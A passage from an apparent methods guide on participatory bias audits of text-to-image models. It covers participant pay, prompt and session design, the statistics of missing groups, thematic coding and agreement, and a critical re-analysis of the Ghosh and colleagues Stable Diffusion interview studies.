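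The workshops also showed that people can have the right profession, in the right place, and still lack the relevant knowledge. Participants in one session had never heard of an *'ohe kāpala*, so they could not have noticed that the model had drawn it wrongly. A Native Hawaiian participant in another session expected many teachers newly arrived from the mainland to use such a picture "without thinking twice". The exemplar tool that Zhao and colleagues describe would therefore let less experienced users pass doubtful cases to people with more cultural knowledge.

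The educators didn't agree on who should run such a tool. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. The researchers developed the examples themselves, with feedback from local educators, and also combined the sketches into the final design themselves. The three who coded the material were cultural outsiders, although two other members of the team were of Native Hawaiian descent. The study mostly concerned written answers, so it is better evidence about how to share control of an audit than about images.

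### Payment and token participation

Payments for this kind of work vary enormously:

| Study | What participants did | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | One interview of 45 to 60 minutes | $20 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One workshop of an hour | $40 gift card |
| Qadri and colleagues | Two focus groups of 90 minutes and a survey | Local equivalent of $300 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Hour-long online workshops | £75 in Britain, 500 rupees in India |
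| *Going PLACES* | Writing prompts and describing harms over 12 weeks | $120 to $150 on average |

Qadri and colleagues paid focus group participants about $100 an hour, not counting the survey. Ghosh and colleagues paid interviewees $20 to $27 an hour, close to the local minimum wage of $20 on which they had based their crowdworkers' pay.

The gap between Britain and India is the hardest to judge. At the exchange rates of early 2025, 500 rupees was worth roughly £4.60, so participants in Britain received about 16 times as much for the same kind of work. Lower prices in India explain only part of the gap, since they would justify a payment of perhaps 2,000 to 2,700 rupees. But both payments are very roughly half a day's pay at typical local wages. The difference is defensible if the money compensates people for their time. If it pays for knowledge that the researchers need and can't get elsewhere,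 it's hard to see why they should pay so much less for knowledge of the *mridangam*, a South Indian drum, than for knowledge of a cane.

Higher pay may also attract people who only pretend to qualify. Qadri and colleagues discarded spam replies, some of which got provinces or languages wrong. Payment by output, which the Nigerian and Ghanaian universities used for *Going PLACES*, can encourage people to rush. In Ghana, 81 people submitted nearly 5,000 different prompts, an average of about 61 each.

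A more basic objection is that participation may change nothing, even when it is well paid. Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in 2022, which *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) explains as a show of inclusion that hides cheap or free labour and gives communities no real influence over the system. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Birhane and colleagues, links such concerns to companies' calls for participation, and notes that people use the term "participation" for several overlapping goals. *Democratic Perspectives and Corporate Captures of Crowdsourced Evaluations* goes further and argues that contributing is itself a form of capture, because people give companies their time, attention and data in a format that suits the companies.

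Token involvement appears to be common. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 participatory AI projects, in a study summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In 94% of the projects, the team chose the stakeholders by criteria it had set beforehand. Only 10% involved stakeholders in deciding the system's scope and purpose, and 5% allowed them to reject the use of AI. Bondre, in an article for an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes the typical failure as consulting people only after the main decisions have been made.

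The objection matters more when the auditor works for a developer, as Qadri and colleagues and most of the *Going PLACES* team did, because participants' knowledge may then improve a commercial product. But a developer's own researchers are also better placed than outsiders to get a model changed.

The most convincing evidence that participants influenced an audit is a record of what their contributions changed. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* counts participation as documented influence traceable to a change in a system or its governance. An auditor could apply this by listing each suggestion, what happened to it and, if it was rejected, why. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) add informedness, consent and agency as conditions for meaningful participation. They studied people who are affected by a system but may never use it, which describes many of the people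 in generated pictures.

Academic auditors usually can't promise that a developer will fix anything, and they should tell participants so before the session. Some people will still want to take part to put a harm on record, while others may reasonably decide that a $20 payment isn't worth it.

### Who writes the prompts

If researchers write the prompts, every participant can respond to the same task, and the results are easy to compare with earlier work. Ghosh and colleagues reused 136 prompts from an automated audit, such as "a front-facing photo of a person from Indonesia", so they could compare people's reactions with similarity scores for the same images. But few people would type that prompt in everyday use, and a front-facing portrait shows little of a person's home, work or relationships, where a stereotype might be easier to see.

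Participants can instead suggest prompts for the researchers to run. Qadri and colleagues asked for full sentences and for up to five examples of events, landmarks, artists or historical figures that would test a model well. They then edited the suggestions into 120 prompts. For example, "A day in Lahore" might produce pictures of daylight rather than of the city, so they changed it to "People spending their day in Lahore". The edit saved participants from discussing an uninteresting mistake, but it also removed a failure that ordinary users would encounter. It's therefore worth keeping the original wording and its pictures.

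The remaining option is to let participants type the prompts, as Bennett and colleagues did with disabled participants in 2025. People can then follow up on what they see. When educators in Hawai'i asked for a picture of *hukilau*, a traditional way of fishing, they first got a historical line drawing. After rewording the prompt, they got more realistic, contemporary scenes. They learned that the model could show the practice as part of present-day life but didn't do so by default. Some of the educators had wondered whether their own prompts were to blame for poor results, and live testing gives people a way to find out.

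With live prompting, participants no longer judge a common set of checked pictures. The instructions they receive also affect which pictures are collected. In *Going PLACES*, participants submitted only pictures they considered harmful. The researchers encouraged longer, more complex prompts and circulated examples of good and repetitive ones each month. The resulting collection shows many ways models can fail, but not how often they do.

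For most audits a mixture works well: a few prompts that everyone sees, then some time for participants to try their own.

### What to record when generating images

Studies differ in how precisely they identify the model. Zhao and colleagues report that their examples came from ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2025, which is helpful, but both are products whose underlying models change. Ghosh and colleagues name Stable Diffusion 2.1, so another team could in principle generate comparable pictures today. A useful record contains:

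- the model and version, the date, and whether the auditor used the model directly or through a public website or app;
- the settings, including image size and, where available, the random seed, a number that fixes the starting noise;
- every prompt exactly as someone typed it, with the rewritten version if the system reveals it, or a note that hidden rewriting may have occurred;
- prompts that the system refused and images that a safety filter blocked;
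- all the images it produced, including those that participants never saw.

Refusals are easy to overlook because they produce no image. But if a filter blocks pictures of women in swimwear more often for one country than for another, the remaining images will make the two countries look more different than the model alone would.

### Which images to show

An auditor can use the first images a model produces or choose a varied set. Qadri and colleagues randomly assigned each prompt to two of four models and took the first two images from each model, so participants discussed four images for each of four or five prompts. This kept the researchers from picking the worst examples, although they had already shaped the prompts.

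Johnson and colleagues generated pictures of each object, grouped them by appearance and selected some from each group. They also added real photographs, partly because they couldn't easily get a model to draw some features correctly, such as the keyboard of a braille notetaker. Participants saw 10 pictures of each assistive device and 16 of each Indian object. This selection is good for finding out what people care about, because it covers many kinds of error and includes borderline cases. But it over-represents unusual pictures, so it can't show how common an error is.

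Removing offensive pictures before participants see them protects those participants but can hide a harm, so an auditor may prefer to leave the pictures in and offer support. *Going PLACES* warned people about distressing content and let them leave at any time without consequences. At the Punjab site, the organisers also paid for a counsellor, whom about 39% of the students used. An hour's interview should be much less taxing than the 12 weeks those students spent looking for harmful pictures, but 39% is high enough to justify planning for support.

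A reasonable compromise is to set aside the worst pictures, describe them in words and let participants decide whether to look. The auditor should report how many pictures were set aside and why. Otherwise, a reader could think the model produced fewer such pictures than it did.

### What an absence shows

Participants often notice that nobody in the pictures looks like them. How much this reveals about the model depends on the number of pictures. Let p be the share of the model's images for a prompt that include at least one member of the group. Each image then has a probability of 1 − p of not including the group. If the images are independent, the probability of seeing nobody from the group in k images is that number multiplied by itself k times:

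P(none in k images) = (1 − p)^k

For p = 5% and four images, this gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81. The table shows some other cases.

| Share of images with the group | 4 images | 12 images | 50 images | 300 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 89% | 61% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 54% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 41% | 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Suppose 5% of the people in a city use wheelchairs, and a model includes a wheelchair user in 5% of its pictures of the city's streets. If each participant looked at a new set of four pictures, about four in five participants would see no wheelchair users. A complaint about this could be justified for other reasons, but the missing wheelchairs wouldn't be evidence against this model.

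The same formula gives an upper limit on p when the group appears in none of k images. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of that result is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is close to 3/k when k is large. With four images the limit is 53%, so a group that appears in half of all the pictures could still be missing from these four. With 50 images it is about 6%. Balestri's software found no Black or Asian faces in 1,600 Gemini pictures. Assuming it didn't miss any, the limit is about 0.2% averaged over the four prompts, which is strong evidence of a real gap.

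The calculation applies only to unselected images from one model with the same prompt and settings. It doesn't work for a mixture such as the 12 pictures from several models that *Going PLACES* participants saw for each prompt. It also requires a group that viewers can recognise, so no number of pictures will show whether a model leaves out people with dyslexia.

The same arithmetic applies to rare demeaning images. If a model produces one in every 100 images, a participant who sees 50 has a 39% chance of seeing at least one, while a service that generates a million images from that prompt would produce about 10,000. When a participant says that a group is missing, the auditor should check by generating at least 300 more images from the same prompt and counting how many show that group.

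## Running the sessions and analysing what people say

Once the images are ready, an auditor has to decide whether participants will look at them alone or in groups, and whether they will respond aloud or in writing.

### Choosing a format

| Format | What it draws out | What it tends to suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured interview (a list of topics, with room for follow-up questions) | Private disagreement, personal history, detailed reasons | Memories that come back only when somebody else mentions them |
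| Focus group (usually six to eight people and a moderator) | Collective memory, such as an old advertisement everyone recognises | Minority views, and anything people wouldn't say in front of the others |
| Individual rating, then a workshop | First reactions, then the reasons people keep or change them | Reactions that don't fit the rating scale |
| Think-aloud (the participant uses the model and talks while doing so) | Hunches, and the prompts people try next | Comparison between participants, since each sees different pictures |
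| Open survey (written answers) | A quick range of views, including from people who would never join a call | Reasons, since nobody can ask a follow-up question |

Health researchers have compared several of these formats. In *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices*, Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues (2024) asked patients, medical staff and policy experts about a new operation for brain haemorrhage. The 17 interviewees raised 58 themes, the 18 focus group members raised 34, and the 43 survey respondents raised 42. The interviews took the researchers 315 hours, compared with 95 for the groups and 81 for the survey. But the interviews also produced far more talk, with 28 conversations, mostly an hour long, compared with five 45-minute group sessions. Per hour of recording, the groups produced more themes.

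Interviews get more out of each person than focus groups or questionnaires. In *Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test* (Rhebergen, Visser and colleagues, 2012), the researchers kept adding sessions in each format until new ones stopped producing new points. Fifteen student nurses raised 29 points in interviews, 33 raised 30 in focus groups, and another 32 raised 21 in questionnaires. Interviews are therefore useful when an auditor can find only a dozen people who know the subject.

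It's less clear which format suits sensitive subjects. FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT* describes an experiment in which the organisation's researchers randomly assigned 350 African American men to 40 focus groups or 40 interviews about health. Without being asked about it, men brought up mental illness 15 times in the groups and six times in the interviews. A disclosure is therefore more likely in a group than in an interview, but any one group member is probably less likely than an interviewee to make it. Each group had about eight men, and if each of them had been as likely to bring up mental illness as an interviewee, it would have come up in about 29 of the 40 groups.

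Groups also tend towards agreement. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* warns of "groupthink" and of unequal power between members. To guard against this, Qadri and colleagues ran separate groups for Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, partly because of political tension between the three countries, and split groups of more than six into two rooms for the main activities. They also let participants write anonymously on a whiteboard. Johnson and colleagues invited pairs of people who already knew each other, a format between an interview and a group.

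An auditor can also let participants respond to each other's views without meeting. Woudstra and colleagues interviewed some people a second time and put other participants' views to them anonymously. The second round produced no new themes, but the share of themes that came from more than one kind of participant rose from 25% to 58%. For a first audit, single interviews are usually the safest choice, with an anonymous second round if there's money for it. A focus group makes more sense when the subject is a shared history.

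### A one-hour session

Suppose an auditor is interviewing someone who grew up in Accra about four pictures from the prompt "a teacher in Accra". The hour could run as follows:

1. Consent and content warning (5 minutes). The auditor explains who will have access to the recording and what kinds of upsetting pictures may appear. The participant can skip any picture or stop.
2. Expectations (5 minutes). "If you asked for a picture of a teacher in Accra, what would you expect to get? What would you like to get?"
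3. Viewing (5 minutes). The participant looks at the pictures and writes down first reactions.
4. Open questions (15 minutes). "What do you notice?" comes first, then "What did it get right?" and "What did it get wrong?" The auditor doesn't mention bias, stereotypes or harm.
5. Sorting (10 minutes). The participant orders the pictures from most to least fitting and explains the order. With more pictures, some researchers use diamond ranking, a grid with few places at the ends and many in the middle.
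6. An acceptable picture (10 minutes). "Suppose a school textbook needed this picture. What would it have to look like?"
7. Debrief (10 minutes). The auditor explains the aims in full, asks what the questions missed and checks how the participant wants to be described.

The warning comes first because people can't meaningfully consent without knowing what they are about to see. The question about expectations has to come before the pictures because people can't reliably recall afterwards what they expected. Without it, an auditor may mistake resignation for approval, since someone who expected a stereotype and got one may not object. The question can also affect how people respond. In the experiment by Munir and colleagues, talking about their own lives first led people to give higher harm ratings, so every participant should get the same question.

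Examples of harm can narrow what people look for. In *WeAudit* (2025), researchers showed 11 people examples of harmful pictures, then asked them to test Stable Diffusion while thinking aloud. They later added a sample report and a list of harm types. Two participants mostly tried prompts based on those examples, and another said such a list could stifle creativity. But most of the 11 didn't draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to, so giving no guidance can also limit what people test. An auditor can ask people to think about places and jobs they know without suggesting what might be wrong with the pictures.

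Open questions can bring up points that a prepared list misses. Rhebergen and colleagues had drawn up a list of 22 points from earlier work, but asked the nurses for their own reasons before showing it to them. Of the 35 points the nurses raised unprompted, 14 weren't on the list.

Leading questions do similar damage. "Is this offensive?" invites a yes. Johnson and colleagues instead asked whether a picture could be shown to represent the object or should never be shown, and why, which leaves both answers open. Having participants write before they talk keeps other people's opinions from influencing their first reactions. Qadri and colleagues did this in their second round of focus groups. It also helps in interviews, and Rhebergen and colleagues' interviewers left the room while people wrote.

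Sorting makes people choose between pictures they might otherwise all call "fine". The question about an acceptable picture helps people explain what is harmful and why, which all 11 people in the *WeAudit* think-aloud struggled to do. One saw that the "poor people" in a set of pictures all dressed alike, but couldn't say why that was a problem. The researchers' later reporting form therefore asked what the person had observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a fixed version would look like. Some users still found this hard without knowing where the picture would appear, so the question above mentions a textbook.

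It also helps to separate poor image quality from poor representation. If the teacher has six fingers, the auditor can ask whether the picture would be acceptable with five. But bad quality can itself be a harm if it falls mainly on one group, and an auditor who dismisses it as a technical fault will miss this. When 45 students tried the *WeAudit* tool, one from Pakistan thought the pictures of "Pakistani people", which had blurry faces, looked fine until they appeared beside much better ones of "Indian people".

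Comparisons are worth including in most sessions. In *Seeing Twice* (2025), 15 people saw pictures from one model and then from four models side by side, and the researchers concluded that comparison can speed up the discovery of bias. It's best to show the second set after the open questions. Otherwise people may only say which set is worse, even if both are bad.

### Starting from a list of harms: "Queering the Audits"

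Some auditors want participants to cover a wide range of harms, even if their answers are less spontaneous. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes one such session, in which 16 queer people audited four AI systems in 90 minutes at a Queer in AI workshop during the EurIPS 2025 conference. The participants worked in language technology, computer vision, social computing or AI policy, but none had formal training in auditing.

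The organisers gave them a taxonomy called the 4Cs, which researchers originally developed to classify online risks to children:

- content: what a system produces, labels or promotes;
- conduct: how people behave with its help;
- contact: which connections between people it creates or cuts off;
- contract: the terms that people have to accept.

Each of the four groups received a short scenario: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot paid for by personalised advertising, a system that removes "sexually explicit" images, or the work of labelling hateful material to train such systems. The groups used a worksheet to consider what harms could occur, where in the system's development they could arise and what could have prevented them. The worksheet included questions for each stage, such as "Whose data is included?" The groups had 30 minutes for this analysis and 10 to pick their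 main findings. Everyone then compared results.

All four groups traced harms back to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The image moderation group asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition followed. They worried that drag performers and transgender people would lose harmless pictures without being able to find out why. Across the scenarios, participants found that those most exposed to harm had the least say over the terms. The therapy chatbot group also acknowledged that the chatbot's benefits might outweigh its harms for someone with no safe access to a therapist.

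The session shows that people without auditing experience can use a taxonomy to produce specific, organised criticism in half an hour. It's weaker evidence for the patterns themselves. Contract was one of the four headings, and the worksheet asked directly about problem definition and data collection, so at least some participants were likely to mention them. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared structure may have pushed the groups towards similar findings. The scenarios also supplied some answers. The moderation scenario, for example, already stated that the system disproportionately targeted queer creators.

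The scenarios were also hypothetical, and none involved a text-to-image model. Participants drew on what they knew of similar systems and had no outputs to check their concerns against. The researchers didn't run an ordinary technical audit for comparison, so they don't claim that the method finds harms that other audits miss. In an audit of real pictures, the worksheet would work best after the open questions, to catch anything participants hadn't thought of.

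### From a remark to a count

Thematic analysis is a method of coding transcripts and grouping the codes into recurring themes. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published an influential version in 2006. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke describe six phases, and stress that analysts can move back and forth between them. Suppose the participant from Accra says:

> She's always outside, under a tree. My mother taught for thirty years in a classroom with a door and a fan. It's as if they think we have no buildings.

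In the first phase, familiarisation, the analyst reads all the transcripts and makes notes, for example that several people mentioned a parent's job. The analyst should have the pictures at hand, because phrases like "she" or "that one on the left" are unclear without them.

The analyst then codes the data by labelling every relevant passage. A code can stay close to the participant's words or capture something they imply. For example, a remark that an image shows a lesson outdoors could be given the close code "lesson shown outdoors" and the interpretive code "outsiders assume we have no institutions".

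The analyst then groups the coded passages into initial themes. If other participants complained about a nurse with no equipment and a clerk with no computer, the analyst might group those passages with the one about the teacher under the tree, under a theme of missing workplaces. In the fourth phase, the analyst checks the theme against the transcripts. If someone objected that an office looked too luxurious, the analyst needs to narrow the theme or move that passage out of it.

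The fifth phase is to define and name the theme. For Braun and Clarke, a theme is a shared meaning built around a central idea. "The pictures take away the institutions people work in" is a theme because it is the point the remarks share, whereas "buildings" is only a topic. In the last phase, writing the report, the analyst selects quotations and explains how they support the theme.

The auditor still has to name the type of harm and turn the remark into a claim that can be tested by counting. The harm here is mainly stereotyping, with some erasure, since ordinary classrooms disappear. The claim is that the model sets the lesson outdoors more often for "a teacher in Accra" than for "a teacher in Lisbon". To test it, the auditor generates 300 new pictures for each prompt with the same model and settings, then counts those with no wall or roof around the lesson.

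If the result is 120 for Accra and 15 for Lisbon, the claim that the model treats Accra differently holds for this model. If it's 120 for both, the model tends to show teaching outdoors in either city, and the auditor should drop the claim. The participant may still be right that the pictures repeat an old insult, which the count doesn't test.

### Should coders have to agree?

Two analysts may code the same transcript differently. Some teams therefore have two people code the material independently and report Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

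κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each decide whether each of 100 remarks is about missing institutions. Both say yes to 20 and no to 65, so they agree on 85%. The first coder says yes to 30 remarks in all and the second to 25. By chance, they would both say yes 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and both say no 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 60%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

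Standards differ on whether 0.63 is good enough. It counts as "substantial" on a widely cited 1977 scale, which applies that label to anything from 0.61 to 0.80. But McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) point out in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* that the scale's creators admitted its divisions were "clearly arbitrary". The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff wanted at least 0.667 on a similar measure, alpha, even for tentative conclusions. Alpha for these two coders is also about 0.63, which is below his minimum.

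Braun and Clarke reject tests of agreement between coders for their own approach, which they now call reflexive thematic analysis. They regard the researcher's background and judgement as a resource for interpretation, so they don't see it as an error when a second coder reads a remark differently. They don't consider a research team necessary. They accept that other kinds of thematic analysis follow different rules. Some use a fixed codebook and measure agreement, while others use a codebook without treating agreement as the test of quality.

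McDonald and colleagues found agreement tests in only 32 of 251 qualitative papers from two major conferences on how people use computers. They consider the tests useful when several people divide up the coding, apply an existing codebook or report numbers, but inappropriate when developing the codes is itself part of the analysis. They also warn that insisting on agreement can push marginal perspectives aside.

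There is a strong case for measuring agreement between coders whenever a report contains a number, such as "Nine of 12 participants objected to the setting", because readers need to know that another coder would get roughly the same count. However, high agreement shows only that two people apply a code in the same way, and two coders who have never been to Ghana could agree perfectly while both missing a joke.

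Reflexive analysis can support an interpretation of a remark, even one that only a single participant made, but a claim about how common a view was requires consistent coding. An audit can reasonably use both approaches, interpreting the interviews reflexively and then testing whether people agree when they count the new pictures. The researcher's background should not affect a count of visible details, such as whether a lesson has a roof over it.

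The dispute continues. McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, analysed 919 publications that cite the 2019 guidelines and found that interpretive work often coexists with expectations of coding and agreement. They criticise researchers for relying on "pseudo-quantitative" coding or on statements about their own identity, and would prefer an account of how the researchers reached their understanding. Under the method in *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026), a reader who knows the language should be able to see in the data what the analyst found there. For an image audit, that means printing the pictures next to the quotations. Even then, a reader who doesn't know the culture may need help from someone who does.

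### Reporting people who disagree

If seven of the 12 participants objected to the outdoor lessons, two liked the pictures and three never mentioned the setting, the report should give all three numbers. If it mentions only the seven who objected, some readers will assume that the other five approved.

People's reasons matter as much as how many people hold each view. Perhaps one of the two who liked the pictures had taught under a tree in a village school, and thought that people from the city were embarrassed by schools like hers. Her view would change the finding, because the problem would then be that the model draws little except outdoor lessons, not that it draws them at all. A fix that removed them all would leave out her school. An auditor could put her argument anonymously to the others and report whether anyone changed their mind.

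Putting findings to a vote can remove valid ones. *WeAudit* asked 84 crowdworkers to check the students' reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers understood why the student considered the pictures harmful, and unclear writing was the most common reason when they didn't. But in a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm and most of the checkers did not, so a rule requiring majority support would have dropped those reports. The researchers suspect that they came from students whose group was poorly represented among the checkers.

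## A worked example: the 2024 interviews about Stable Diffusion

In October 2024, Ghosh and colleagues published a study that combined embedding scores, a ranking task and interviews, all using pictures from one version of Stable Diffusion. They report enough detail for readers to redo some of the arithmetic, and doing so makes several of their conclusions look different.

### The scores that came first

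Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, asked whom Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts when a prompt names no gender or country. Of their 136 prompts, one was "a front-facing photo of a person", three specified a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender, and the rest repeated these four wordings for each of six continents and 27 countries. They generated 50 pictures per prompt, using random seeds because ordinary users get them.

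To compare two prompts, the researchers averaged the CLIP similarity over all 2,500 pairings of a picture from one prompt with a picture from the other. Pictures of "a person" were most similar to pictures of men (0.64), followed by women (0.59) and nonbinary people (0.41). Among countries, they were most similar to pictures of people from the USA (0.77) and least similar to pictures of people from Papua New Guinea (0.31).

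The gap between countries is large, but the gap between men and women is only 0.05. When Ghosh and Caliskan compared pairs of pictures by eye, the pairs they judged "very similar" mostly scored above 0.63, and those they judged "somewhat similar" mostly scored between 0.51 and 0.63, so the scores for men and women fall just either side of a boundary. The lean towards men is more believable because it recurred in every country except Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt, where "a person" scored closer to women.

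The researchers found the sexualised pictures by accident. Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaces any picture it classes as unsafe with a black square, and 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru came out black. A separate classifier then gave the pictures of Venezuelan women an average score of 0.77 for "sexy", compared with 0.16 for the pictures of British women.

Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that the classifier and CLIP are themselves biased. They defend the classifier by citing earlier work that found it more likely than people to miss sexual content, which is reassuring. Their defence of CLIP, that Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP embeddings, is less reassuring because a measure may fail to detect a bias it shares with the model.

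### The diamond and the people who filled it

For the 2024 study, Ghosh and colleagues reused the prompts and the model version and recruited two groups. One group was 133 crowdworkers, who each ranked pictures of "a person" by how well the pictures matched what they expected from Stable Diffusion. Of the 133, 34 were from Mexico, 26 from the UK and 17 from Nigeria, but only eight were from Asia. Another 14 people started the task but didn't finish it.

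The 14 interviewees were eight women, three men and three nonbinary people from 12 countries, all of whom already used Stable Diffusion. Each chose two prompts that matched their own nationality or gender, such as "a person from India" and "a man from India". They ranked pictures from the set of 50 for each prompt and explained their choices as they went.

Both groups used diamond ranking, which researchers first developed with children. In *Using diamond ranking as visual cues to engage young people in the research process*, Clark (2012) asked pupils and school staff to stick nine photographs onto a sheet of paper, with their favourite at the top and the one they most disliked at the bottom. The diamond has rows of one, two, three, two and one, and pictures in the same row count as equal.

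Dunn points out in *Diamond's Are a Girl's Best Friend... and a Great Data Collection Tool!* that the first and last places in an ordinary ranked list are easy to interpret, but the middle ones aren't. Dunn considers the discussion while people fill the diamond more important than where the cards end up. One of Clark's participants refused to complete the diamond because they thought no picture deserved to be last.

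Nina Lutz, who wrote the 2024 study with two others, had used the method before. In *We're not all construction workers*, Lutz and Aragon (2024) interviewed TikTok users of Latin American descent in the United States. They gave participants 20 faces to place in 12 cells, so that people had to leave some out and talk about why. They analysed only the conversations, not the rankings.

Ghosh and colleagues used a larger diamond and did count the crowdworkers' rankings. It has 20 cells, in rows of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A horizontal line separates rows 4 and 5 so that people wouldn't treat all eight pictures in the middle as equal. Each person chose from 50 pictures, so 30 stayed out of the diamond.

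### The rankings against chance

Ghosh and colleagues compared the rankings with a score for each picture: its average similarity to the other 49 in the set. They describe the highest-scoring picture as the one that Stable Diffusion "considers closest to the given prompt". The formula doesn't support that description. Scale every embedding to length 1, call the embedding of picture j u and the average of all 50 embeddings m, and the score is:

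score of picture j = (50 × (u · m) − 1) / 49

Subtracting 1 removes the picture's similarity to itself. Only u · m differs between pictures, so the score ranks them by how close they are to the average of the set. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so if a model produced 45 dogs and five cats for the prompt "a cat", the top-scoring picture would almost certainly be a dog.

Levi and Gilboa (2024) call this measure conformity in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*. In a standard collection of captioned photographs, it correlated almost perfectly (0.9998) with similarity to the average. High-scoring photographs tended to show common scenes, while low-scoring ones often showed distinctive people or objects. The score therefore measures how typical a picture is. To measure closeness to the prompt, an auditor would need a measure such as CLIPScore.

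The rankings should also be compared with chance. If 133 people each chose 20 of 50 pictures at random, each picture would be chosen 133 × 20 / 50 = 53.2 times on average. Each cell accounts for 133 / 50, or about 2.7, of that total.

| Picture | Place by typicality | Times chosen | Where people put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the five most typical | 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th | 31 to 39 each | Most often in row 5 |
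| The other one of the five | 3rd | 74 | 39 times in row 8, 16 in row 7 |
| Most frequent in the top two rows | 40th | Not reported | 14 times in row 1, 5 in row 2 |
| Second most frequent there | 38th | Not reported | 5 times in row 1, 13 in row 2 |
| Average under random choice | | 53 | About 3 times in row 1 or 8, about 5 in row 2 or 7 |

The crowdworkers weren't choosing at random. Random choice would give about 95% of the pictures a total between 42 and 64, but the actual totals ranged from 26 to 83.

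The result for the third most typical picture is the most convincing. Row 8 has a single cell, and 39 of the 133 people (29%) put this picture in it. They agreed much less about the best match. The most popular choice for the top cell got only 14 votes. It's odd that so many people rejected a picture so close to the average of its set. Badly drawn eyes might explain it, if the embedding hardly registers them, but so might many other things. Ghosh and colleagues don't describe the picture or report any reasons from the crowdworkers.

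They take the low totals for the other four typical pictures to mean that these only slightly matched expectations. This is doubtful, because a picture that people consider a terrible match can get a high total if many of them put it at the bottom. Placements in row 5 aren't much evidence either, since rows 4 and 5 are the longest and would receive 40% of the placements by chance.

Typical pictures also have the most lookalikes in the set. Someone shown ten similar faces will probably select one or two of them, so the ten split the selections that one distinctive face would get.

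Vote-splitting could also explain the favourites. The six pictures that appeared most often in the top two rows were all from the less typical half of the set. If typicality made no difference, that would happen only about 1% of the time. But perhaps most people put a typical face at the top, and their votes were spread over so many lookalikes that none became a favourite. Averaging the typicality of all 133 pictures in the top cell would help settle this, and Ghosh and colleagues have the data to do it.

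The wording of the task is also ambiguous. Someone's "expectations" of Stable Diffusion could be what they predict it will draw or what they think it should draw, and a cynical user would rank the pictures very differently under the two readings. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the pictures differ strongly from what the model's "global user base" expects, but that claim is too broad for a sample with eight people from Asia and a quarter of its participants from Mexico.

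### Missing people

The interviewees' part of the study is easier to interpret because they gave reasons. Several complained of erasure. The British woman had expected a roughly even split between men and women for "a person from the UK" but saw mostly men. This fits the 2023 scores, in which the British "person" was much closer to men (0.67) than to women (0.51).

The Bangladeshi woman asked whether the interviewer was showing her the right pictures. "I'm literally not seeing any women here," she said of the pictures for the prompt "a person from Bangladesh". Yet Bangladesh is one of the countries where the 2023 score was slightly higher for women (0.58) than for men (0.56), though the difference is probably too small to mean anything. Counting the women in the 50 pictures would take a few minutes and show whether she was right, but the paper doesn't give a count.

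A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his sets of images, only "tall white guys with beards". An Indian man from a city saw "rural lifestyles" throughout his images. He thought this made sense, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had hoped for one or two pictures of people like him.

By the formula for absences, his observation is strong evidence that the model rarely depicts city dwellers. If 10% of its pictures showed them, only 0.5% of 50-picture sets would contain none. This assumes a viewer can tell from a portrait that someone lives in a city.

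The evidence is much weaker for a small group. The Bangladeshi woman said of her Indigenous community, "We're small but we're there." She saw nobody from it among the 50 pictures of "a woman from Bangladesh", which she otherwise found fairly accurate.

UPR Info's *Factsheet Bangladesh INDIGENOUS* (2023) puts the country's Indigenous population at about 1.6 million, or 1%, based on the 2022 census. If the model drew Indigenous women in that proportion, the chance of seeing none in 50 pictures would be about 61%.

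Indigenous activists dispute the census. According to The Daily Star's *Ethnic population in 2022 census*, they put the Indigenous population at 3 million or more, nearly 2% of the country's total. At that share, the chance that a perfectly proportional model would leave Indigenous people out of 50 pictures falls to about 40%. But the participant was looking for her own community, which the study doesn't name. Barua quotes a census figure of 483,299 for one community, about 0.3% of the population. The same model would leave that community out about 86% of the time.

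Her set therefore can't show that Stable Diffusion draws Indigenous people less often than their share of the population.

Her complaint doesn't depend on that, though. She said she knew she was in a minority and was still disappointed. Most people generate only a few pictures at a time, so they might almost never see a community of this size even if the model showed it in proportion to its numbers. Generating more pictures won't settle whether a model should show small groups more often than their numbers suggest, because this is a question of fairness.

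### Villages, masks and identical noses

Participants from Pakistan, Bangladesh and India all described their pictures as rural. The Egyptian woman said her country was "a lot more than sands, pyramids and sphinxes". The Chinese woman noticed people in face masks, which she attributed to Covid. Ghosh and colleagues link the masks to the association of Chinese people with the virus, an association that has contributed to hate crimes.

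The Venezuelan woman thought her pictures were too much alike. "They all have the same nose!" she said. A British nonbinary participant made a similar remark about another set. Ghosh and colleagues checked both remarks with the typicality score and concluded that it confirmed them. Their figures don't support this:

| Set of 50 pictures | Lowest and highest average similarity to the rest |
|---|---|
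| "A person" | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| "A woman from Venezuela" | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| "A person of nonbinary gender from the UK" | 0.60 to 0.77 |

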